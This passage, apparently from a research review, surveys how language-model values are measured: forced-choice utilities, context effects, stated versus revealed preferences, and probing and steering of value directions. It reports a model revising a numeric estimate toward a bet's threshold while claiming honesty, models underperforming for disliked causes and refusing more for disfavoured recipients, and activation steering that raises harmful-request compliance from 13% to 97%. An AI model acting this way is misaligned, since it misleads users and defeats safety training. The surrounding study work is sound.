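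The researchers conclude that the forced format largely creates the preferences it appears to measure. This may go too far, because if a model answers "No preference" whenever two utilities are fairly close, a forced choice can still reveal a small but consistent lean. Developers also train assistants to treat people equally, and this training may affect explicit statements more than forced picks. Still, a model that always answers "No preference" probably has no strong preference between the two lives.

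The experiment compared one life with one life, so it did not test the ten-to-one rate directly. A direct test would offer GPT-4o the same five-point scale for a choice between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person. If it preferred to save the ten, the reported rate would not hold in this format. If it answered "No preference" again, its answer would not depend on the number of lives.

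The same researchers also tested preferences that a model reveals indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. There were 100 pairs of letters for each of six cultural dimensions. Five models then rated the letters, and the researchers varied the format:

- Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly affected the ratings on five of the six dimensions.
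- Rating the two letters separately instead of comparing them affected three.
- Asking for reasons before the rating affected three.
- Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach affected three.

The researchers chose the three roles because they should not lead to different views of a letter. That is debatable, since a hiring manager and an applicant may reasonably look for different things. Changing the number of points on the scale gives no good reason to judge a letter differently, although it had only small effects.

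### Preferring, trusting and caring

A question about which option a model "prefers" also leaves open what kind of preference it is about. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses several more specific questions. For each pair of prominent people, it asks a model:

- which of the two it would work for and support;
- whose growing influence it would welcome more;
- which of them it trusts more to do the right thing;
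- which of them it cares about more.

The questions about companies are versions of the first three, and those about countries cover only influence and trust. The language model gives a brief reason before each choice. The Center fits a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and publishes a ranking for each question and an overall ranking.

These questions could have different answers. Many people care more about a sick child than about a judge they have never met, but would trust the judge more with a legal decision. If a model's four rankings of people were nearly identical, one general dimension of approval would explain most of them. If they differed, a single ranking would miss up to three further dimensions. Correlating the published ranks would show how similar the rankings are.

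### The same choice in a different writing task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured depended on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long records of unrelated software engineering work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these versions. But none of the changes gave the models a different reason for choosing.

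In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and with no task. One line before the options described the task, and another after them told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before it chose. The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and together they made more than 1.2 million choices.

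Anthropic had already reported something similar in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of that model. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the card shows that models' choices between two options change substantially depending on who asks and how, but the evidence covers only a narrow scenario about welfare and one family of models.

#### Ranking countries

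In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. The models' choices differed significantly between contexts in 37% of the 300 tests, which covered each pair of contexts for every model and trait. The share was higher for matters of taste (40%) than for democracy and life expectancy (31%).

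They compared this with ordinary prompt noise by repeating the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Change | Significant tests |
|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The figure for temperature is what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The paraphrase figure is rough because it comes from only 30 tests, but it is well below the figure for the writing task.

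All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual in video blog scripts, and countries of the Global North higher than usual when they had no task. An earlier audit of ChatGPT found a bias towards the Global North without giving the model a task, so it may have measured the bias where it is strongest. Models also grouped countries differently depending on the trait. One model might group the United States with Canada for one trait and with Czechia or France for another. A factor analysis of country preferences could therefore find different factors in different contexts, as well as different scores on the same factors.

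#### Ranking outcomes

The second experiment used the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, gains and debts of up to $100 million, animals saved, more computing power for AIs, and a nuclear war. Each model compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each context. The researchers then fitted a separate set of utilities for each context, with the utility of "no change" fixed at zero.

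The overall order hardly changed. On average, the rankings from two contexts correlated at 0.96. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The two figures are compatible because a rank correlation depends on the squared changes in rank, d²:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about four places. Trhlik and colleagues measured an average change of 2.5 places. A change of that size can reverse the order of many neighbouring outcomes, but it is too small to put a nuclear war above a cured disease.

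Some kinds of outcome moved more than others:

| Domain | Average change in rank | Significant changes | Rank correlation within the domain, least similar contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 | 34% | 0.83 |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% | 0.71 |
| The model itself | 2.7 | 22% | 0.84 |
| AI agency | 2.7 | 19% | 0.92 |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% | 0.86 |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% | 0.92 |

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context affects preferences most on questions that facts do least to settle. Differences in how close the outcomes' utilities are could also produce this pattern. The list contains 14 outcomes about human life, which differ only in the region and in whether someone avoids death or gains a year of life. If their utilities are close together, a small shift can reorder them. The utility of a nuclear war is so far from that of most other outcomes that even a large shift would not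 change its rank.

Spacing can't explain every change in ranking, however. Amounts of money have an obvious order, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked them almost identically in every context. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings of the same amounts correlated at only 0.60 between the two least similar contexts, because the Reddit task raised the utility of being in debt. In school essays, Claude also ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in video blog scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

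The researchers describe Claude as the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B as the least, but that order depends on the measure. Outcomes moved by an average of 2.6 places in Claude's ranking and 2.7 in Llama's. More of Claude's changes were statistically significant, probably because its answers were less noisy. Claude's exchange rates, however, did vary more than Llama's.

#### Exchange rates across contexts

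Trhlik and colleagues calculated the exchange rate between two outcomes in each of five contexts by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's. They then divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the result was 2.47. It was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude. The value of a human life, measured in money, varied by a factor of about 1.9.

The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, and it would exceed 1 even if they differed only by noise. Two contexts chosen at random typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which probably contributes to the factor of 22 or more for a tenth of the pairs. The study's paraphrase test covered country rankings, so it doesn't show how much these ratios would vary between two wordings of the same task.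 Repeating the utility experiment with paraphrases would provide that baseline.

A video blog script is written in the user's voice, so a model writing one may be predicting what a typical video blogger would say rather than expressing its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues distinguish their tasks from instructions to play a character, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Both have the same effect on anyone who relies on the model's choices.

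### Do the numbers add up?

Forced choices show the size of a preference only indirectly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for dollar amounts instead. The models estimated what a described person would pay, whereas the preferences discussed above were the models' own.

The researchers gave each model a short description of someone's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels, then asked two kinds of question. In the first, they asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. In the second, they named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

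The answers to the two kinds of question should agree. Suppose a traveller would pay at most $300 for a hotel room that costs $200, and at most $420 for another that costs $250. The first room is worth $100 more than its price to the traveller, and the second $170 more. The price of the second room could therefore rise by $70 before the traveller stopped preferring it, so the answer to the second kind of question should be $70.

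Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions to each of six models, 15 times each. They looked for the item values that best explained all the average answers, without assuming how those values depend on features such as room size or travel time. They ran a separate test for each of nine descriptions. For Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, no set of values fitted in any of the nine tests. Qwen 3.6 27B failed four tests. Its average misfit for hotels was the largest of all, so it probably passed the other five because its answers varied more and the tests could not rule out chance.

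The typical misfit was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. Most of it came from differences between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons but clearly favoured opposite items in only 2% to 13%. As with GPT-4o's exchange rates, the order of the options was more consistent between question types than the size of the gap between them.

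These results have two limitations. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and what people say they would pay is known to depend on how researchers ask.

A failed test doesn't show how many extra numbers a full description would need. If the answers to one kind of question were always half as large as the other kind predicted, a single scaling factor would account for the difference. If the discrepancy varied by item, each item might need two values instead of one.

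### What one context leaves out

The correlation of 0.96 between contexts shows how easily a count of dimensions can miss this variation. Suppose that a researcher takes one model's rankings of the 50 outcomes in five contexts and that every pair of rankings correlates at exactly 0.96. A principal component analysis with the contexts as variables gives one eigenvalue of 4.84 and four of 0.04. The first component accounts for 97% of the variance, and the participation ratio is

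5² / (4.84² + 4 × 0.04²) ≈ 1.07.

Almost any rule for choosing the number of components would lead the researcher to report one dimension, a general order from bad outcomes to good ones. All the reversals between contexts are in the other 3%, including Claude's reversal over AI self-modification and human deaths. A study with one context has a single column of data, so it can't detect the four smaller dimensions.

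A developer might not have to get each of the four additional contexts right separately. With "no change" fixed at zero, each context has 49 free average utilities, so the four could add up to 196 numbers to a model's description. They would add far fewer if each context shifted many outcomes together. The shared move towards the Global South in video blog scripts suggests that some shifts do work this way.

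Finding the true number would take many more contexts. Researchers could subtract each model's average ranking, look for common directions in what remains, and check whether those directions predict the model's choices in contexts left out of the analysis. Trhlik and colleagues have released their data, but it covers only five contexts, which can reveal at most four such directions per model.

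## Whether stated preferences affect what models do

Most of the factors and utilities described so far come from answers to hypothetical questions. Suppose forced choices revealed two independent factors across models, concern for people and concern for animals. Concern for animals would be a factor of the models' values only if models that scored high on it also treated animals differently from low-scoring models when giving advice, choosing tasks or using tools. Otherwise, the factor would only describe how models answer questions about animals, and a developer's mistake about it would do little harm.

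### Naming a favourite painting

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether models follow their fitted utilities when they can answer in their own words. One question asked which single painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The researchers counted how often a model named the option with its highest utility. The share rose with MMLU scores and passed 60% for the largest models. Guessing among the ten paintings would give 10%, so the utilities seem to carry over from picking "A" or "B" to open questions.

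However, a model's answer to a question about a museum fire may differ from what it would do in one. The model may choose the same painting in both formats because it knows which is the most famous, whether or not it would do anything to protect that painting.

### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the prospect of a preferred outcome makes a model do better work. They fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, in four domains. One domain covered political policies, and the other three covered saving lives in groups defined by religion, nationality or animal species. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% and ranged from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 combinations of model and domain. Some of this consistency is easy to achieve, because the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

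The models then took part in imaginary competitions in which they wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same study, gives the example of an essay about replacing street parking with bike lanes. The researchers told the model that if judges chose its essay as the best, a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas.

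Each model wrote two versions of every text. For one, the promised outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and for the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two versions in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided. The researchers also made four other comparisons in the same way:

| Version A | Version B | Judges preferred A | 95% interval |
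|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-utility outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These percentages exclude ties. In the main comparison, 54% of the 8,400 pairs were ties, so the high-utility version won about 24% of all pairs and the low-utility version about 22%. Even at the top of its interval, the preferred outcome raises the win rate only 3.6 points above the 50% expected by chance, while an appeal to use "the maximum care and effort available to you" raises it 26.8 points.

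The other comparisons rule out several mundane explanations for the null result. The appeal for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. This needed checking because Zhou and Ackerman had first tried standard tests of mathematics, science and programming, where a similar appeal changed nothing, so a null result on those tests would have been uninformative.

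Models wrote worse texts when the sponsor would fund something harmful, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, even after the researchers removed refusals. This shows that models take in what the sponsor will fund. The models were not already doing their best in every version, since the appeal for effort produced better texts than the children's hospital version, while the high-utility outcomes did not. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably improve the texts, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

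However, the harmful outcomes test something different from the main comparison, where most low-utility outcomes were still good, such as saving one person instead of a thousand. A model might do worse work for bad causes without doing better work for better causes. Results from the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps hint at this, with the high-utility version winning 57.3% of the time. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, this result came entirely from the policies and seems to reflect poor work for disliked policies rather than extra effort for favoured ones.

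The models may also not have believed the offer. When a reader of the post raised this objection, the researchers replied that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning, and that harmful outcomes did have an effect in the same kind of prompt. The second point is only partly convincing, because safety training could make a model respond badly to any mention of bioweapons, even if it didn't believe the outcome was real.

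Another possibility is that developers have trained models to work equally well for any acceptable cause. A good translator may care a lot about pandas and still translate just as carefully for a client who doesn't. The null result is therefore strong evidence that these preferences don't motivate models to write better, but weaker evidence that the models have no preferences.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

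*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined several kinds of behaviour. Five unnamed models compared 72 possible donation recipients, which the researchers call only "entities". In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. For every model, the ranking implied by this advice correlated with its preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98.

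The match is less surprising than it looks because the preference question was which recipient has "the most positive impact on the world", and a person deciding where to donate probably wants to know the same thing. A model's advice could reflect only its estimate of which recipient does more good, and no other preference for that recipient.

Refusals are harder to explain this way. The researchers repeated each donation question until they got a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing. They said donating is a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals for the least-preferred quarter of recipients and 96% to 99% for the most-preferred quarter. But low-ranked recipients may also be more controversial,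 and developers train models to be careful with controversy. Comparing equally controversial recipients would help separate the effect of preference from the effect of this training.

Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. In a reading test, the user promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a given recipient if the model answered a yes-or-no question correctly. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, two showed no clear relationship, and one tended to be less accurate for them. In one of the first two models, accuracy correlated with preference at 0.64 but rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Averaging over 9,427 questions removes so much noise that a tiny effect can produce a high correlation. A factor analysis of such averages would give accuracy a large loading even though preference hardly affects it.

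The researchers also tested models on 53 general tasks that require tools and 16 computer-security challenges, and found no significant differences between each model's five most-preferred recipients and its five least-preferred. However, the experiment was too small to detect weak effects. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may suppress preferences during such tasks, or that the preferences are learned associations too shallow to affect what models do. If training suppresses them, they could reappear in models trained less strongly to be helpful, or in situations where it is unclear what would be helpful.

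### Self-descriptions and observed behaviour

Contreras tested whether his five questionnaire factors match what models do. He gave the same 25 models 20 everyday requests, five times each, and had 151 people rate a sample of the responses for the same five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. On average, the models' questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them can't explain the result. Claude Opus 4.6's questionnaire answers described it as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

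Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. So a factor can be highly reproducible in questionnaire answers, as these were, and still predict almost nothing about behaviour. These traits are habits more than values. Raters also scored only the five traits that Contreras had already found, so the behaviour could have a different number of factors.

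Some studies find a closer match between stated preferences and behaviour, partly because they ask about a specific action. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. The answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average for risk-taking in a card game, honesty about confidence, and giving in to social pressure, which is about as strong as the correlation in people. A general personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing. In a test of stereotyped associations, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias correlated with more biased answers.

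A model can read its own earlier answers in the same conversation and may just be staying consistent with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a new conversation, the relationship between answers and behaviour remained for honesty and stereotypes but largely disappeared for social pressure. The models' behaviour under social pressure wasn't consistent from one conversation to the next, so no questionnaire could have predicted it.

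Some comparisons of "stated" and "revealed" preferences don't involve real behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers about general principles with their choices in concrete scenarios. For example, it asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then whether a car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would hit two other people. Across 23 such principles, the probability of following the principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But sacrificing two people is a different trade-off from sacrificing one, and Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios are hypothetical too.

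In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues infer a model's preferences from its decisions under uncertainty. They ask the model for a decision and for the probabilities of the unknown facts, then calculate which weighting of the possible errors best explains its decisions. For example, if a model puts the chance of a disease at 20% and still recommends treatment, its decision implies that a missed case is at least four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Wang and colleagues report that this study found only moderate coherence.

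*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of games, comes closer to testing whether the same dimensions appear in answers and actions. It describes preferences over four things: the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality between them, and the effect on the environment. The researchers fitted these preferences to the models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there is no future round to plan for. The prediction errors were most consistent for the model's own payoff, while those for the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

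Models may also differ more in what they do than in what they say. According to Wang and colleagues, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models agree almost perfectly on stated values but often depart from them in behaviour. Wang and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they gave 20 models free time. When asked to write about anything, the models wrote contemplative essays 84% of the time. When given tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Agreement in what models write, including the utility convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found, could therefore hide differences in how they act.

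### Choices with no right answer

Preferences have a clearer effect when a model can choose what to do. When Wang and colleagues offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task, the models were usually more likely to choose the shorter one for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted effect implies that a model would choose an otherwise similar question without an unwelcome answer about 86% of the time. Because the models had to do the work they chose, these results are better evidence that preferences affect behaviour than hypothetical choices, such as one between a kayak and a parrot.

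Models' preferences can affect their choices even when they are asked to choose at random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in new conversations to pick one of two at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When it could use a clock as a source of random numbers, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often read the time before deciding which numbers would mean which activity. A coin-flip tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. Some of the bias may come from models choosing what would be best for the friends, since ratings of what would be best for them were similar to the models' own preferences.

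Betley and colleagues also found that a promised donation can change a model's answer. A user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate repeatedly until it reached 36 million, writing along the way that it was being honest.

In another experiment, models tried to send money with a tool that always failed. They made more attempts for recipients they said they liked, with correlations from 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8. There were only about 15 recipients, so the lowest correlation could be due to chance. But the result suggests that preferences sometimes affect how hard models try as well as what they choose. Zhou and Ackerman did not find this effect on effort for writing.

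The experiments suggest that expressed preferences affect which option a model picks, recommends or declines much more than how well it does an assigned task. Training may explain the difference. A developer can reward a better essay whatever cause it supports, but no single "random" pick is wrong, and no number of retries for a failed payment is correct. Betley and colleagues make a similar point about why such biases are hard to train away. Researchers could test this by promising the same high- and low-utility outcomes for a good essay and for a successful payment, then comparing the effects on writing quality and on the number of attempts.

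If answers and behaviour vary separately, a count based on answers alone will be too low. Suppose a table has five self-description scores and five behaviour ratings for each model. If each self-description matched the corresponding behaviour perfectly, the ten columns would have at most five dimensions. With correlations as low as those Contreras found, they could have up to ten. A developer who corrected a model's answers on all five traits might then still have to correct its behaviour on all five.

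## Value directions inside the network

A model's answers about its values can be inconsistent with its behaviour, but the same network produces both. In open-weight models, researchers can look for values in the network's internal state, change that state, and see what else changes.

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or part of a word. In Qwen2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations, trained to predict something such as whether a sentence is about fairness. Its weights define a direction in the same space. In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running and observe how its output changes.

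A model could represent every value judgment as a position along a single direction from bad to good, or it could have a separate direction for each value. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions are almost at right angles.

### A direction that predicts choices

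Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each outcome's fitted utility from the model's activations on a description of that outcome. The probes were more accurate in larger models, where they predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices.

A probe can predict a model's choices without detecting any preference. If a model dislikes most disasters, a probe that recognises disasters will predict many of its choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had the models choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included mathematics, coding and fiction, then fitted utilities to the choices and trained probes to predict them. The predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for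 Qwen on new tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of the training. The probes also did better than similar ones trained on embeddings of the tasks, which capture only what a task is about.

The direction also affects choices. When Gemma chose between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to its activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the sign and size of the change, Gemma picked a given task anywhere from 1% to 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

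One direction can therefore encode much of what a model prefers even if the model has many independent preferences, just as one scale can measure the temperatures of cities that vary independently. A task's position along the preference direction can also change. When a prompt told the models that they adored cheese, or made a similar claim about another subject, the probe's scores predicted how their choices of related tasks would shift (a correlation of 0.95). When Gemma played an evil character, harmful tasks went from scoring 4.5 points below harmless ones to 1.2 points above them.

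### Good, true or likely to succeed?

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for a general scale without fitting it to any preferences. They gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements on various topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and balanced the set so the model supported about half of them. The model either chose between supporting and opposing each statement or rated it from 0 to 9. The researchers then ran a principal component analysis on the activations in each of the 48 layers.

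The two answer formats gave the most similar first components at layer 28. There, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.89 with the model's final decision. No other component correlated with the decision above 0.3. Steering along this first component also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, and whether it chose "correct" or "incorrect" in a neutral sentence. It did not affect choices between words like "apple" and "banana".

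The component's 26.3% share of the variance is large, since 175 statements allow up to 174 components. But the other components account for nearly three quarters of the variance, some of which presumably reflects what each statement is about. The balanced set made the component larger, because statements that the model uniformly supported would have varied little along it.

This component may measure agreement more than value. Lu and colleagues derived another axis from true and false statements about the order of letters, and the statements' positions on the two axes correlated at 0.995. This overstates the match, because any two directions that cleanly separate true from false statements will give a correlation near 1. Steering provides better evidence. When the researchers pushed the model away from the right answer to questions about alphabetical order, it made more mistakes and invented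 reasons for them. To defend putting "ice" before "house", it wrote that "i" comes before "h". The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found also separated true from false statements, although they trained it only on choices between tasks.

A direction that appears to represent "good" can instead be a forecast of success. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used artificial conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule, and compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after a passage satisfies the rule. Correct code scored higher than corrupted code along the resulting direction, and shifting the model's activations along it made the model less likely to stop and correct itself. The researchers then trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest score among the options in 36%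 of trials, up from 21% before the training. A direction that tracks whether things are going well can therefore respond to a trained preference without representing morality.

These studies used different models, so they don't show whether approval, truth and expected success share one direction. They suggest that models have a fairly general signal for evaluation, but they don't establish how many separate considerations feed into it.

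### Distinct directions with a common part

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of the six moral foundations that Kirgis used to compare models. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small model without assistant training.

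The six directions had a mean cosine of 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, and their mean cosine was only 0.013. For k directions of equal length with a mean cosine of c, the first component's share of the total is about

(1 + (k − 1)c) / k,

provided that the overlaps are similar and the analysis doesn't subtract the average direction first. With six directions, this gives:

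| Directions | Mean cosine | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 17% |
| Non-moral concepts | 0.013 | 18% |
| Moral foundations | 0.26 | 38% |
| Non-moral concepts, one shared neutral set | 0.53 | 61% |

The moral foundations share a substantial component, but 62% of the total lies outside it. If every pair had a cosine of 0.26, the participation ratio would be about 4.5 out of 6. These numbers fall between what a single moral signal and six unrelated ones would produce.

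The last row of the table shows how much the overlap depends on the method. When Reblitz-Richardson compared all the non-moral concepts with the same 40 neutral sentences, their directions overlapped twice as much as the moral ones, because each included the same contrast with the neutral set. The moral probes used matched sentences, which avoids this problem. Emotion could still explain some of their overlap, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and the comparison included no emotional but non-moral concepts. But directions learned from so few sentences are also imprecise, which makes them look less alike than they are.

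Care and sanctity were in the same cluster in 10 of the 16 layers. Kirgis also found that these two were strongly correlated across models, although with 15 possible pairs this could be a coincidence. The directions didn't form the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts, which are care, fairness and liberty, and loyalty, authority and sanctity. But six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have given a statistically significant result.

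Models may represent conflicts between foundations partly along dimensions separate from those of the foundations themselves. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. If the model represented this dilemma as a simple mixture of care and authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane of the care and authority directions. On average, only 12% of a dilemma direction (measured by squared length) lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4% for planes of other foundations. Each dilemma probe was trained on only about 16 pairs of sentences, so noise probably lowered the 12% figure.

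The overlap looks larger for the ten Schwartz values. Han and colleagues computed two directions for each value, one from ordinary replies and one from replies written under an instruction to prioritise that value, and extracted the axis the two shared. In a principal component analysis of the ten shared axes in Qwen2.5-7B, two components explained 72.5% of the variance and arranged the values roughly as the Schwartz circle predicts. If the ten axes were unrelated, any two components would explain about 22%, because the analysis first subtracts the average axis, which would leave nine equal components.

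The 72.5% describes how the values differ from one another within one model. It is not evidence of a general good-or-bad signal, because subtracting the average also removes whatever all ten directions have in common. Some of the structure may also come from similarities between the replies. The other 27.5% of the variance could be spread over up to seven more dimensions.

Han and colleagues also found a common component that looks like a general tendency to follow instructions rather than a value. For each of the ten values, they took the direction for instructed replies and subtracted the direction for ordinary replies. The ten differences had a mean cosine similarity of 0.48. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the average difference, while prompting it to comply with harmful requests, raised the success rate on one set of requests from 13% to 97%. Because of this common component, value directions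 derived from prompts may overlap even when the values are unrelated.

Directions show what a model represents, but not which of its parts produce a verdict. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studies those parts in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 227 pairs of phrases checked by five human annotators. Some pairs are moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involve prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, such as checking a surprising statistic before citing it or taking it on trust. A third kind describes things, such as a harvest, without judging anyone's conduct.

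The researchers ran each model on the worse phrase and replaced the output of one *attention head* (a component that brings in information from earlier words) with its output for the better phrase. They then measured how much the verdict changed. They had already picked out the ten heads in each model that seemed most important for moral verdicts. If those heads were specific to morality, they would account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence or manners. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". Removing the heads weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, on both moral and other pairs.

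The models could nevertheless tell the standards apart. When Liga and colleagues asked which standard a phrase fell under, the models rated the annotators' answer most probable 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of eight models, removing the internal direction for the moral category weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and other verdicts by less or not at all. Models therefore seem to judge theft, rudeness and carelessness with a shared mechanism while still distinguishing between them. Damage to that mechanism would affect many judgments at once, but two models with the same mechanism could still disagree about whether a particular act is wrong.

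### Pushing one value and watching the others

Steering gives a more direct test of independence, because researchers can steer a model towards one value and measure the effect on the others. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 values, the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory plus objectivity. They collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer. They steered models towards each value in turn and recorded how often the models picked the value-expressing answer to questions about the other 19, which gave 380 effects for each steering method.

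The results depended on the method used to find the directions. Some methods compare the activations for the two kinds of answer. Their directions resembled the Schwartz circle (a rank correlation of up to 0.51), and steering with them tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. Other methods search for the direction that best produces the desired answers when used for steering. These methods changed the target value about as well, but their effects on other values hardly followed the circle.

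A model can therefore express one value more strongly without the side effects that the theory predicts, as Qwen2.5-7B did when given Zhang, Chen and colleagues' prompt about power. However, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted each value's average effect before comparing the results with the circle, so the absence of a circular pattern doesn't mean that the other values didn't change. The directions also matched the circle less closely after assistant training. For the best method on Qwen3.5-9B, the match fell from 0.51 in the base model to 0.33.

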